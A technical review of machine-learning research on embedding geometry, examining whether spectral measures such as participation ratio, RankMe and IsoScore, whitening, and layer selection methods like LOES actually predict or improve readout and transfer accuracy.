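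For text, the correlation between participation ratio and accuracy reverses sign. It was −0.96 across eight BERT-type encoders that Yadav fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and −0.94 across four models on a three-way task about whether one sentence implies another. The number of classes may explain the reversal, because under complete neural collapse the participation ratio is one less than the number of classes.

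| Task | Classes | Value under full collapse | Least accurate model | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8 text encoders | 2 | 1 | 4.43 | 1.27 |
| Sentence pairs, 4 text encoders | 3 | 2 | 5.21 | 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 11 image networks | 10 | 9 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

In each row, the more accurate model has a ratio closer to the collapsed value, so better accuracy goes with a lower ratio when there are few classes and a higher ratio when there are many. The ratio may therefore mostly reflect how well a network has learned its own training labels. This explanation is incomplete, because another group of Yadav's CIFAR-10 networks had ratios between 9.2 and 10.0 but accuracies of only 86 to 88%.

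Across 15 generative language models, Yadav found a correlation of 0.69 between the last layer's participation ratio and "compression", defined as log(last layer's ratio / first layer's ratio). Neither quantity measures accuracy, and both include the last layer's ratio. If the logarithms of the two ratios were uncorrelated and had equal variance, the logarithm of the last layer's ratio would still have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with compression.

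To test for causation, Yadav added noise to the last-layer features of three trained CIFAR-10 networks. In a ResNet-18, the participation ratio rose from 9.8 to about 229 and accuracy fell by 1.5 points. In a DenseNet-121, the ratio rose by 666 and accuracy fell by 75.7 points. Across all measurements, the correlation between the changes in the ratio and in accuracy was −0.94. Yadav concludes that the geometry causes the accuracy, but noise corrupts the features and also spreads their variance, so the two changes would occur together even if neither caused the other. The correlation also has the opposite sign to the one found across the 52 classifiers.

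A second experiment kept only the top principal directions of the same ResNet-18. Keeping 9 of the 512 directions lowered accuracy by 0.05 points, while keeping 8 lowered it by 3.02, although the participation ratio fell by only another 0.7. Ten class means span up to nine directions after centring, so the larger drop probably came from deleting a direction that the classifier needed.

### From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100

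In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of transfer. They trained five types of network on CIFAR-10 from scratch, with four learning rates, four weight decays and three random seeds. All the networks fitted more than 99% of their training images and scored 88 to 95% on test images. Chou and colleagues then froze the networks and fitted readouts on CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10.

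Chou and colleagues' main measure is a dimension for each CIFAR-10 class's cloud of points, weighted towards the points that matter most for separating classes. On their poster, the correlation between this measure and CIFAR-100 accuracy ranges from 0.68 to 0.95 across the five network types, while the correlation between CIFAR-10 accuracy and CIFAR-100 accuracy ranges from 0.12 to 0.76. The average participation ratio within classes was also a strong predictor. They suggest that networks with very compact classes have become too specialised. A network that maps all dogs to one point has discarded the differences between dogs, and a new task may depend on them.

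These measures need the CIFAR-10 labels, because the eigenvalues of the overall covariance don't show how much of the variance lies within classes. Untrained networks have a very high dimension and generalise poorly, so the relationship applies only among networks that have learned the original task about equally well. When Chou and colleagues tested the networks on corrupted images of the original ten classes, ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy was the best predictor.

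They then tried the measures on 20 architectures for which the software library PyTorch provides an older and a newer set of ImageNet weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet. The measures correctly predicted which set would do better on new datasets in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right 37% of the time. The 126 comparisons cover 14 architectures and nine datasets, and the measures favoured the older weights for 13 of the architectures. Always choosing the older weights would have been right in 85 comparisons (67%), so the measures may have detected little more than a difference between two training recipes.

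### Mixed collections of encoders

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* is the largest test of label-free scores. It covers 260 vision models of several architectures, trained with and without labels, and compares each score with the accuracy of a nearly unpenalised least-squares readout. Because many of the models are closely related, the significance tests resample whole groups of similar models. The table gives each score's rank correlation with accuracy.

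| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food-101 | Flowers-102 | Places-365 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| RankMe divided by d | −0.14 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.01 | −0.55 |
| Condition number | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.37 | −0.76 | −0.18 | −0.21 |

RankMe has a significant positive correlation with transfer performance on five of the six datasets, but all five correlations disappear when RankMe is divided by the number of features d. Much of its apparent success may therefore arise because encoders with more features have higher ranks and also tend to support better readouts. α-ReQ's correlations are not significant on four of the six datasets.

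Encoders with a higher condition number were, if anything, more accurate. *A Comparative Study* attributes these positive correlations to the least-squares solver, because most of them vanish when a nearest-neighbour classifier replaces the readout. But numerical trouble from a high condition number should lower accuracy, which would make the correlations negative. The number of features, d, is again a possible cause, since the condition number of a power-law spectrum also grows with d.

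The study's readout is nearly a least-squares fit, because its penalty on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-100 is only 2 × 10⁻⁸ on the per-sample scale. Least-squares predictions don't depend on the spectrum, so these correlations must come almost entirely from other properties of the encoders, such as their size, training data or objective.

Intrinsic dimension, which is not a spectral measure, predicted readout accuracy best. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) estimates it from how the length of the shortest tree connecting the points grows with the number of points. Across 33 self-supervised encoders, this estimate's rank correlation with readout accuracy was about −0.8 on four datasets. However, no label-free score was always best for choosing training settings. Among I-JEPA models, the one selected using IdEst had 66.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.9% using RankMe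 and 49.0%, the worst available, using α-ReQ. Among VICReg models, the one selected using RankMe was the best, with 69.1%, compared with 65.5% using IdEst. Mordacq and colleagues point out that VICReg's training objective itself encourages a high rank.

Smaller studies also report failures. *Manekko* (2026) finds that effective rank does not predict which encoders of three-dimensional medical scans perform better. This test is weak because it estimates the rank from 10 scans at a time, which caps the estimate at 10. In language models, *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports that the participation ratio correlates poorly with performance on tasks about meaning, although it usually tracks how well a layer predicts brain activity. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate Llama models tend to have a lower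 intrinsic dimension in the last layer, but calls this dimension only a weak proxy for generalisation.

### When rank rises and the encoder gets worse

Comparing checkpoints from a single training run removes most confounders, since the architecture, data and objective stay the same. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) makes this comparison for LeJEPA encoders trained on synthetic images. Each image was generated from three known numbers, two for its shape and one for its energy, so Kakati could fit ridge readouts for all three at every checkpoint to see what the encoder had kept.

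In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the readouts improved, then abruptly got worse and never fully recovered, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In all 13 runs that Kakati checked in detail, RankMe rose between the start of the decline and the end of training, and it still did in 11 of them after subtracting the mean. In every run that declined, the stage with the highest RankMe came at or after the start of the decline. Choosing that stage lowered R², the share of variance that the readouts explain, by a median of 0.21, which was no better than taking the last stage.

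Each encoder lost one combination of the three numbers and kept the others, so its features could spread over more directions while becoming less useful for that combination. The evidence comes from small encoders and a simplified version of LeJEPA, and a masked autoencoder, which is a different method, did not decline on the same images. The result is still a counterexample to RankMe in the setting that suits it best, comparing encoders trained with the same method.

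### Shesha and the stability of geometry

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) proposes a score called Shesha that does not depend on the spectrum alone. The method splits the features at random into two halves, computes the cosine distance between every pair of inputs from each half, and measures the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over 30 splits, and it is high when either half of the features is enough to recover which inputs are similar.

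Rotating the features can change Shesha a lot without changing the eigenvalues. In one of Raju's examples, rotating them onto their principal directions lowered Shesha from 0.903 to nearly zero. Rotation doesn't change ridge predictions either, so two encoders with very different Shesha values can give identical ridge predictions.

Raju found the same in a comparison of 170 pretrained vision models on six datasets. DINOv2 transfers well, but its Shesha values were in the lowest quarter on five of the six datasets. Raju proposes Shesha for cases where a readout uses only some of the features, not as a general measure of quality. For those cases, Raju also computed LogME, which uses labelled examples to estimate how well a linear model on the features explains the target. On five of six datasets, encoders with higher Shesha values had readouts whose accuracy varied less between random subsets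 of features, after controlling for LogME. LogME's relationship with this variation held on all six after controlling for Shesha.

### Why a score needs the target

Swapping the uneven encoder's two variances, so that ear shape gets 1.9 and body size 0.1, leaves every spectral score unchanged. But on a task that depends only on body size, the swap raises the tuned ridge error from 0.68 to 1.61.

A spectral score can still detect that an encoder has lost directions, since no linear readout can recover a direction with no variance. This probably explains why RankMe works best when comparing encoders trained with the same method. Some of a method's hyperparameter settings cause dimensional collapse, and the collapsed encoders have both low rank and low accuracy. When collapse is rare, differences in accuracy depend more on which directions the encoder has kept and how much variance it gives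 them. Wei and colleagues traced the advantage of pretrained networks to better alignment.

The useful directions do not need to have high variance either. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) measured how well readouts recover known factors and how much of the features' variance those factors account for. Within one family of models, readouts recovered the factors better from the larger encoders, although the factors accounted for a smaller share of the variance in those encoders' features. So most of the variance that a spectral score summarises can have little to do with the task.

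Labels help even when they are used only to compute a score. On a benchmark with six target datasets, *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compares LogME, which uses labels, with a label-free score based on structure that many vision encoders share. The median τ was 0.45 for LogME and 0.19 for the label-free score. A revised label-free score, which uses only the most reproducible directions, reached 0.50, but LogME reached 0.63 in that comparison. The revised score's value was about 3.3 times that of IdEst on the same targets.

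## Do language embeddings improve when they are made more isotropic?

Language researchers test the effect of anisotropy by changing the spectrum of one encoder's embeddings (its vectors for words or sentences). This is more direct than comparing finished encoders, which also differ in size, training data and objective. Making the embeddings more isotropic usually helps plain language models judge similarity by cosine, but classifiers fitted on the same vectors usually gain nothing or get worse.

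### How the interventions work

Mu and Viswanath's 2017 method subtracts the mean from every word vector, finds the principal directions of what remains, and deletes the components along the top few. Their rule of thumb is to delete about one direction in a hundred. This reverses the normal practice of discarding the weakest directions, but they found that the top two largely encode how common a word is, which has little to do with its meaning.

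Whitening rescales every direction and deletes none. If the covariance is Σ = UΛUᵀ, with the eigenvalues in Λ and the principal directions in U, the whitened vector is

z = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (x − m)

Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, so all the eigenvalues become 1. A variant called ZCA whitening then multiplies the result by U to return it to the original axes. This is a rotation, so both versions give the same cosines.

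BERT-flow (Li et al., 2020) replaces this linear map with a normalising flow, an invertible neural network that learns to map the sentence vectors to an isotropic Gaussian distribution. The flow can be nonlinear, but it has to be trained, whereas whitening only requires computing the mean and covariance of the vectors.

SimCSE, from Gao, Yao and Chen in 2021, changes the encoder itself. In the version without labels, the encoder processes each sentence twice with different units randomly switched off, which gives two slightly different vectors h_i and h_i′. Training then minimises the average over sentences of

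−log [ exp(cos(h_i, h_i′)/τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(h_i, h_j′)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant called the temperature. The numerator pulls the two versions of a sentence together, and the denominator pushes different sentences apart, which spreads the vectors out. This is contrastive training. Post-processing can only reweight what a frozen encoder already provides, whereas contrastive training can change what the encoder represents. Better similarity scores after SimCSE are therefore weak evidence that isotropy caused the improvement.

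### Why cosine similarity depends on the spectrum

Cosine similarity has no weights to fit. For two centred vectors, the inner product is a sum of terms x_i y_i over the principal directions, and each term's typical size is the eigenvalue μ_i. The uneven encoder has eigenvalues 1.9 and 0.1, so body size counts 19 times as much as ear shape. Whitening divides each term by μ_i, and deleting a direction sets its term to zero. Both are ways of guessing the right weights without labels. A readout learns its weights from labels, and a readout fitted by least squares makes the same predictions before and after whitening.

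A short calculation shows when the guess helps. Let a_i and b_i be the whitened features of two animals, and suppose that people judge their similarity as Σ t_i a_i b_i, where t_i is the importance of direction i. Over random pairs, the correlation between the encoder's inner product and the human judgement is

Σ μ_i t_i / √(Σ μ_i² · Σ t_i²)

It equals 1 when the spectrum is proportional to importance, which is the ridge matching rule with importance in place of target power. If all directions are equally important, it reduces to √(PR/d), where PR is the participation ratio.

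| What the judgement depends on | Uneven encoder (1.9, 0.1) | After whitening |
|---|---|---|
| Body size only | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 95% body size, 5% ear shape | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| Both equally | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Ear shape only | 0.05 | 0.71 |

Whitening therefore helps similarity search when the largest directions carry something irrelevant, and hurts it when they carry meaning.

A large mean vector does less damage than the term "narrow cone" suggests. If the mean m is much longer than the deviations from it, the cosine of two vectors is about 1 − D²/(2‖m‖²), where D is the distance between them measured at right angles to m. Every cosine is then close to 1, but pairs with a smaller D still have higher cosines. Benchmarks usually report the rank correlation between cosines and human ratings, which depends on the order of the cosines, not their range.

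### Similarity scores before and after

Mu and Viswanath deleted three directions from word2vec and two from GloVe, then compared the cosines between word vectors with human ratings on seven sets of word pairs. Agreement with the ratings, on a scale of 100, rose by an average of 1.0 points for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe. The largest gain was on rare words, where GloVe rose from 46.4 to 52.0. GloVe fell from 77.0 to 74.4 on the oldest set, although Mu and Viswanath call the improvement consistent. Scores for whole sentences, represented by averaged word vectors, improved by an average of 4% over 21 datasets. Scores on word analogies improved by only 0.4%, probably because solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, which already cancels the common mean.

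Parupudi ran a similar test in 2026 on 19 text encoders and seven sets of sentence pairs. In nine of the encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. GPT-2 was the most extreme, with 41% of its variance in one coordinate and an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between random sentences. The table gives the average rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct answers.

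| Top directions removed | Nine anisotropic encoders | Ten more even encoders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.324 | 0.602 |
| 1 | 0.364 | – |
| 10 | 0.417 | about 0.588 |

Deleting the top ten directions improved all nine encoders. Parupudi also tested whether deleting any ten directions would have the same effect. Measures based on ranking the coordinates, or on summing absolute differences, beat cosine by 0.055 on these encoders. Deleting the top ten directions removed 87% of that advantage, while deleting ten random ones removed 10%.

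Post-processing closed only a third of the gap between the two groups. Contrastive training probably explains much of the rest, since most of the encoders with even spectra had it, and it teaches an encoder which sentences belong together. Two encoders are exceptions to this pattern. E5-Mistral is anisotropic despite contrastive training, and other measures beat cosine on it. Multilingual BERT has an even spectrum without contrastive training, and other measures do not beat cosine on it.

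The evidence on whitening is more mixed. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports that whitening greatly improved word similarity scores for GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT, changed word2vec's by at most 0.027, and slightly lowered scores on STS-B, a benchmark of sentence pairs. Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA, did not help SimCSE, and lowered the scores of OpenAI's embeddings and of two AnglE models, which had been fine-tuned for similarity. This pattern fits the calculation above if fine-tuning had already given the meaningful directions most of the variance.

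### Linear classifiers on whitened embeddings

Forooghi and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the original and whitened embeddings on seven datasets. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Features | Original | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 79.47 | 76.28 |
| SBERT | 768 | 81.67 | 77.61 |
| SimCSE | 768 | 80.10 | 76.65 |
| AnglE-BERT | 768 | 79.51 | 76.98 |
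| OpenAI embeddings | 1,536 | 84.45 | 77.29 |
| AnglE-LLaMA | 4,096 | 84.30 | 70.45 |
| LLaMA | 4,096 | 81.45 | 66.24 |
| LLaMA 2 | 4,096 | 81.39 | 66.40 |

Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of 56 comparisons. It raised AnglE-BERT's accuracy on one dataset from 82.66% to 82.80%, although the paper reports that whitening lowered accuracy without exception.

These losses are consistent with the result that whitening leaves least-squares predictions unchanged, because Forooghi and colleagues fitted their classifiers by gradient descent, which acts like a ridge penalty on weak directions if it stops early. Whitening removes that penalty by making weak directions as quick to fit as strong ones, so the classifier also fits the noise in the weak directions. The least-squares formula gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. With 10,664 film-review sentences, estimating the weights adds about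 8% to the noise variance for BERT's 768 features and 62% for LLaMA's 4,096. On that dataset, whitening lowered BERT's score by 2 points and LLaMA's by 11.

Whitening can do more damage when there are more features than texts. If the whitening matrix is then computed from the whole dataset, every text ends up equally far from every other, so a classifier trained on some of the texts learns nothing about the others. On a dataset of 3,777 texts, fewer than LLaMA's 4,096 features, whitening cut LLaMA's accuracy from 90.4% to 60.8%. AnglE-LLaMA still reached 72.3%, so some structure must have survived. A fairer test of isotropy would estimate the covariance from a large separate collection of texts and tune a penalty for both the original and the whitened features.

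### Recent models change their spectrum with the task

Many recent embedding models take both a text and a prompt that describes the task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, gave several such models the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages under different prompts and computed the IsoScore of the resulting embeddings. The table adds the equivalent participation ratios.

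| Model (features) | IsoScore, classification prompts | Participation ratio | IsoScore, similarity prompts | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 (3,584) | 0.005 | 20 | 0.078 | 282 |
| E5-Mistral (4,096) | 0.006 | 24 | 0.044 | 181 |
| SFR-2 (4,096) | 0.008 | 33 | 0.053 | 219 |
| mE5-large-inst (1,024) | 0.019 | 21 | 0.140 | 144 |

The texts are identical, so only the prompt can explain the difference. A classification prompt specifies which distinctions matter, and the model can give those most of the variance. A similarity prompt does not specify them, and the embeddings vary along more directions.

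The models also differ in how many features each task needs. gte-Qwen2 lost little classification accuracy when Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only its first eight features. With two features, it averaged 76.3 on classification, slightly above the 75.7 that an older model, E5-large, reached with all 1,024. Scores for similarity and document search fell steadily as they removed features, although gte-Qwen2 lost only about 1.5 points on search with 512 features.

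Tsukagoshi and Sasano note that larger models have lower IsoScores. This is partly because IsoScore penalises unused dimensions. E5-small has 384 features and an IsoScore of 0.44, which corresponds to a participation ratio of 170. gte-Qwen2 scores 0.078 under similarity prompts but spreads its variance over more directions than E5-small does.

They also measured a SimCSE model based on BERT-large. Its IsoScore was 0.161, compared with 0.019 for the original BERT-large using its sentence token and 0.097 averaging its word vectors. Contrastive training made the embeddings more isotropic, but the size of the change depends on the pooling method. In the classification results above, the smaller SimCSE model was only 0.6 points more accurate than BERT.

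### Does isotropy conflict with clusters?

The claim by Mickus and colleagues that isotropy is incompatible with clusters would also explain the split between similarity and classification, because they hold that linear classifiers need clusters. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The silhouette score compares a point's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. A high score needs short distances within groups and long ones between them.
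2. The variance along a principal direction is half the average squared difference between pairs of points along it. IsoScore rises with the cosine between the list of these variances and a list of ones.
3. Maximising that cosine therefore means maximising the squared distances between all pairs, including pairs with the same label.
4. Points with the same label must be close together for clusters and far apart for isotropy. Both are possible only if every point has its own label.
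5. A linear classifier scores a point d against a class vector c by their inner product, which equals ½(‖d‖² + ‖c‖² − ‖d − c‖²). Training raises the score of the right class by moving d towards c, and at the optimum each class collapses to one point.

The third step fails because it drops the cosine's denominator and so leaves the total variance, which measures scale. Multiplying every feature by 10 raises the total variance a hundredfold but doesn't change IsoScore.

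The conflict remains when there are few classes. If each of C classes collapses to a point in a space of d features, IsoScore is at most (C − 2)/(d − 1), which is 0.02 for ten classes and 384 features. Perfect isotropy under this collapse needs at least d + 1 classes.

Even this doesn't show that a linear readout needs anisotropic features. If the features form a round Gaussian cloud and the label is the sign of the first feature, there are no clusters and the eigenvalues are all equal, but a linear readout can classify every input correctly. The fifth step describes where training pushes the features if it may move them freely, and the experiments support that much. When Mickus and colleagues trained the output vectors of three sentence encoders on eight standard language tasks, IsoScore and silhouette score correlated at −0.84 or stronger in every case. But they measured only the training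 data, and they acknowledge that enforcing isotropy could still be a reasonable way to avoid tying the features to one classification.

Their paper also cites a 2023 study of text clustering by Ait-Saada and Nadif, and summarises it as finding that high anisotropy gives good clusters. Tsukagoshi and Sasano cite the same study for the weaker claim that more isotropy need not improve clustering. Common clustering methods rely on fixed distances, so they do well, as cosine does, when the high-variance directions separate the groups. Those directions do not always separate them. When Mu and Viswanath removed the mean and top directions from word embeddings, word2vec's score on a test of sorting words into categories rose from 72.0 to 81.7, while GloVe's stayed at 86.6.

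### I-STAR

Post-processing leaves the encoder as it was. Rudman and Eickhoff instead changed isotropy during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Their method, I-STAR, minimises

task loss + c · (1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is the version of IsoScore that works on small batches. A positive c pushes the model towards isotropy, and a negative c pushes it away. They fine-tuned ALBERT, BERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks, including judging reviews, answering questions and rating sentence similarity, and averaged each result over five random seeds.

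With a negative c, I-STAR beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, tied in one and lost in five. The changes ranged from −1.15 to +1.23 points, with a median of +0.29. That median is similar in size to the standard deviation between seeds, which was typically about 0.3 points, or about 0.14 for an average of five seeds. I-STAR also had two extra settings to tune, with three negative values of c and four levels of shrinkage. If Rudman and Eickhoff chose the settings on the same data they report, picking the best of twelve equally good combinations would produce an apparent gain of about 0.2 points.

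Their plots of performance against IsoScore* are better evidence because they also include positive values of c. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on question answering, a small test of textual inference, and STS-B. ALBERT showed no strong trend on two tasks.

Fine-tuning on STS-B usually fits an output layer to the human ratings. That layer can reweight directions, so it does not need the even spectrum that helps cosine similarity. This may explain why the STS-B result differs from studies in which isotropy improved sentence similarity.

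I-STAR is weaker evidence about frozen features. It changes the whole network and computes IsoScore* on token vectors pooled from all layers, so differences between the layers' means count as variance. The final features passed to the output layer could become more or less isotropic than this global score suggests. Rudman and Eickhoff also point out that fine-tuning has few steps to reshape a pretrained model, so their results don't show what would happen if a language model had isotropic representations from the start of pretraining.

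### Time-series forecasting

In *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting*, Shelim, Xu and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion for models that predict future values of a series, such as electricity demand. They ran five pretrained transformers without fine-tuning on 12 real and 10 synthetic datasets, and report that stronger isotropy was associated with lower error.

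Their measure groups the last layer's vectors into clusters, subtracts each cluster's mean, and averages the cosines between vectors of different tokens, with values near 0 treated as isotropic. After centring, that average is near 0 for any symmetric cloud of vectors, round or flat, so it does not measure the spread of the eigenvalues. It moves away from 0 mainly when a cluster is lopsided, with a few long vectors on one side and many short ones on the other. Judged by the eigenvalues, the models are extremely anisotropic. In Chronos-Bolt, which has 512 features, one direction holds at least 80% of the variance in every layer.

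Forecasters that choose among discrete values compute a score for each value and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax. Adding a constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so low training error does not determine the scores, which a later task might use. Shelim and colleagues say that isotropy solves this problem, but a zero mean is enough, whatever the eigenvalues. Each score is the inner product of the context vector with one value's vector, so if the value vectors average to zero, the scores for any context sum to zero and cannot all shift together.

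The experimental evidence is mostly pairs of results. For the model Moirai, one retail dataset had a cosine of 0.0020 and a normalised error of 0.0061, while another had 0.1931 and 0.1255. Because datasets differ in difficulty, such pairs are weak evidence about the representation. It is more informative to change only the length of the input. On a seasonal series, shortening the input from 500 steps to 100 raised Chronos-T5's cosine from 0.00076 to 0.0011 and its error about 12,000-fold, from 0.0000066 to 0.0793. But on a linear series, the same model had an error of only 0.000025 with a cosine of 0.2474. The cosine can therefore rise with error within one dataset and still be useless for comparing datasets.

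### Which disagreements come from poor measures?

Rudman and Eickhoff attribute most of the conflict in the language literature to measures such as average cosine, which respond to the mean. They are right about studies that subtract the mean, find a lower average cosine, and credit isotropy with the better similarity scores. The scores may well have improved, but the covariance did not change. Their explanation also applies to CosReg, a penalty on high average cosine that shifted the mean of BERT-type models without evening out their variances. CosReg did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in 20 of 27 combinations, which is evidence against penalising the mean in this way but doesn't show whether equal eigenvalues help. The time-series study has a similar problem, since its measure can't detect an uneven spectrum.

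Whitening improves similarity scores for some models while lowering their classification accuracy, and better measures of isotropy do not explain why. Whitening equalises the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance matrix by construction, and Forooghi and colleagues confirmed this for LLaMA 2, whose IsoScore rose from near 0 to nearly 1. Its sentence-similarity scores improved, but its classification accuracy fell by 15 points. The effects differ because cosine similarity gives more weight to directions with larger eigenvalues, while a fitted classifier learns its own weights.

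It is also unclear why Mu and Viswanath's method helped neural text classifiers. Removing the mean and top directions from the word vectors improved performance in 34 of 40 combinations of classifier, dataset and word vectors, by 2.85% on average. The classifiers are nonlinear networks trained on top of the vectors, so better-scaled inputs may simply have made training easier. Subtracting the mean in one run and deleting the top directions in another would show how much of the gain depends on the spectrum.

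## Does choosing isotropic layers give better readouts?

An engineer can fit a readout to any layer of an encoder, not only the last. The eigenvalue spectrum changes with depth, so the engineer could choose the layers with the most even eigenvalues. Unlike comparisons between encoders, comparing layers within one network also keeps the training data fixed, and usually the number of features.

### Do middle layers beat the last one?

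Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks from MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The improvement was 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that the last layer is too specialised for the training objective, such as predicting the next word. The comparison slightly favours the middle layers, because the best of many layers, chosen after the scores are known, will often beat any single layer fixed in advance.

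In most vision encoders (ViT, BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE), by contrast, accuracy on ImageNet rose all the way to the final layers. The exception was AIM, which did best in its middle layers. AIM predicts image patches in sequence, much as a language model predicts words.

More recent work on text often finds that the best layer is closer to the end. *ReverseEOL* (2026) finds that the next-to-last layer of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 is the best or nearly the best for judging sentence similarity. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores dip in the middle layers and usually peak in the last few. Models trained to produce embeddings gain even less from using an earlier layer. According to *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), jina-embeddings-v4 scores best at its final layer, by more than 2.5 points, and the best middle layer of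 Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B scores 80.16, compared with 80.10 for the last.

The best layer also depends on pooling. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) fitted readouts to every layer of 25 text models. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61% of cases when the readouts used averaged token vectors, and in the last third in 67% of cases when they used the vector of the special token that BERT-type models place at the start of a text.

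None of this shows that better layers are more isotropic. In the language model Pythia-410M, Skean and colleagues found that all but one of their measures of representation quality, which include the entropy of the spectrum, were higher in the layers that performed worse.

### How LOES works

Batra and colleagues made isotropy an explicit part of choosing layers. Their method, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), picks three or four layers and joins their features. It needs a calibration set of labelled examples, normally 20% of the training data, and works as follows:

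1. For each layer, fit a ridge regression from the centred features to the class labels, coded as zeros and ones. Choose the layer with the lowest value of the mean squared error plus α(1 − R), where R is the isotropy ratio.
2. For each remaining layer ℓ, subtract whatever the features X_S of the chosen layers already predict, using a tiny constant ε for stability:

   X̃_ℓ = X_ℓ − X_S(X_SᵀX_S + εI)⁻¹X_SᵀX_ℓ

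3. Fit a ridge regression from X̃_ℓ to the part of the labels that the chosen layers have missed. Call its mean squared error Loss.
4. Add the layer with the lowest score:

   Score = Loss + α(1 − R) + γ·Red − η·Tri

5. Fit the new layer's original features to the original labels, add the result to the running prediction, and return to step 2.

The redundancy, Red, is the largest value of ‖X_ℓᵀX_j‖/(‖X_ℓ‖‖X_j‖) over the chosen layers j, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Tri is the average area of a triangle formed by three class centres, and it is large when the centres are far apart and don't lie on a line. The default weights are α = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

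Steps 3 and 5 don't do quite what their descriptions suggest. Step 5 fits each new layer to the full labels, so if two layers each predict the labels well, the running prediction is about twice the labels. The part "missed" is then roughly the labels with their sign reversed, so step 3 no longer measures what a further layer would add.

The redundancy term also measures anisotropy. If layer ℓ is an exact copy of a chosen layer j, Red equals 1/√PR, where PR is the layer's participation ratio. A duplicate's redundancy is therefore 0.1 if the participation ratio is 100, but 1 if the layer has a single active direction. For two different layers, Red can't exceed (PR_ℓ · PR_j)^(−1/4). Penalising redundancy thus favours layers with flatter spectra, even when α is zero.

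### Results on text, images and sound

The table compares readouts on the last layer of frozen encoders with readouts on the layers chosen by LOES (three layers for images, four for text and sound). Accuracies are percentages averaged over datasets.

| Encoder | Datasets | Last layer | LOES | Smallest and largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 7 image | 60.6 | 65.2 | +0.6, +9.4 |
| DINOv2-S | 7 image | 73.3 | 78.0 | +0.6, +12.3 |
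| DeiT-B/16 | 7 image | 71.2 | 77.6 | −0.3, +19.1 |
| ModernBERT | 7 text | 54.3 | 64.9 | +1.5, +23.0 |
| BERT-large | 7 text | 67.6 | 73.3 | +1.2, +20.0 |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 | 3 speech | 71.3 | 86.8 | +7.4, +31.2 |

Across six image encoders and seven datasets, 37 of the 42 changes were statistically significant gains. DeiT had the only two significant losses, 0.19 points on Mini-ImageNet and 0.25 on Stanford Dogs. DeiT learned to classify ImageNet, which contains both datasets, so its last layer had already been trained for the task.

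Much of the gain can come from using three layers instead of one. For frozen DINOv2, joining the last three layers raised average accuracy by 1.9 points, while using the layers LOES chose raised it by 4.6. The 2.7-point difference came mainly from two datasets, car models (10.0 points) and bird species (5.2). On the other five, it ranged from −0.2 to 1.9 points. For MAE, LOES chose the last three layers on the representative tasks that Batra and colleagues list, so the gain there did not come from finding better layers. The clearest evidence for selecting layers comes from ModernBERT, where joining the last four layers raised the average only from 54.3 to 56.3.

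Batra and colleagues also trained a readout on each of the 220 possible sets of three layers from BERT-base. On MTOP, which sorts commands to a voice assistant into 11 domains, the best set reached 97.83%, LOES 96.67% and the last layer 95.51%. On a test of emotion in tweets, the best set reached 71.08%, LOES 69.39% and the last layer 68.40%. LOES's improvement over the last layer was therefore half that of the best set on MTOP and 37% on the emotion test. Both of the best sets included layer 3, but LOES chose a later layer instead. The comparison doesn't include the accuracy of a typical set, so it can't show how much better LOES is than choosing layers at random.

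### What does the isotropy term add?

The gains above come from the whole method. To see which terms matter, Batra and colleagues varied the terms' weights for ModernBERT on MTOP, choosing four layers each time.

| Terms in the score | Calibration texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (last layer only) | – | 81.4% |
| Fit | 64 | 90.6% |
| Fit | 512 | 90.9% |
| Fit and redundancy | 512 | 93.0% |
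| Fit and isotropy | 64 | 95.9% |
| All four | 64 | 95.9% |
| All four | 512 | 96.0% |

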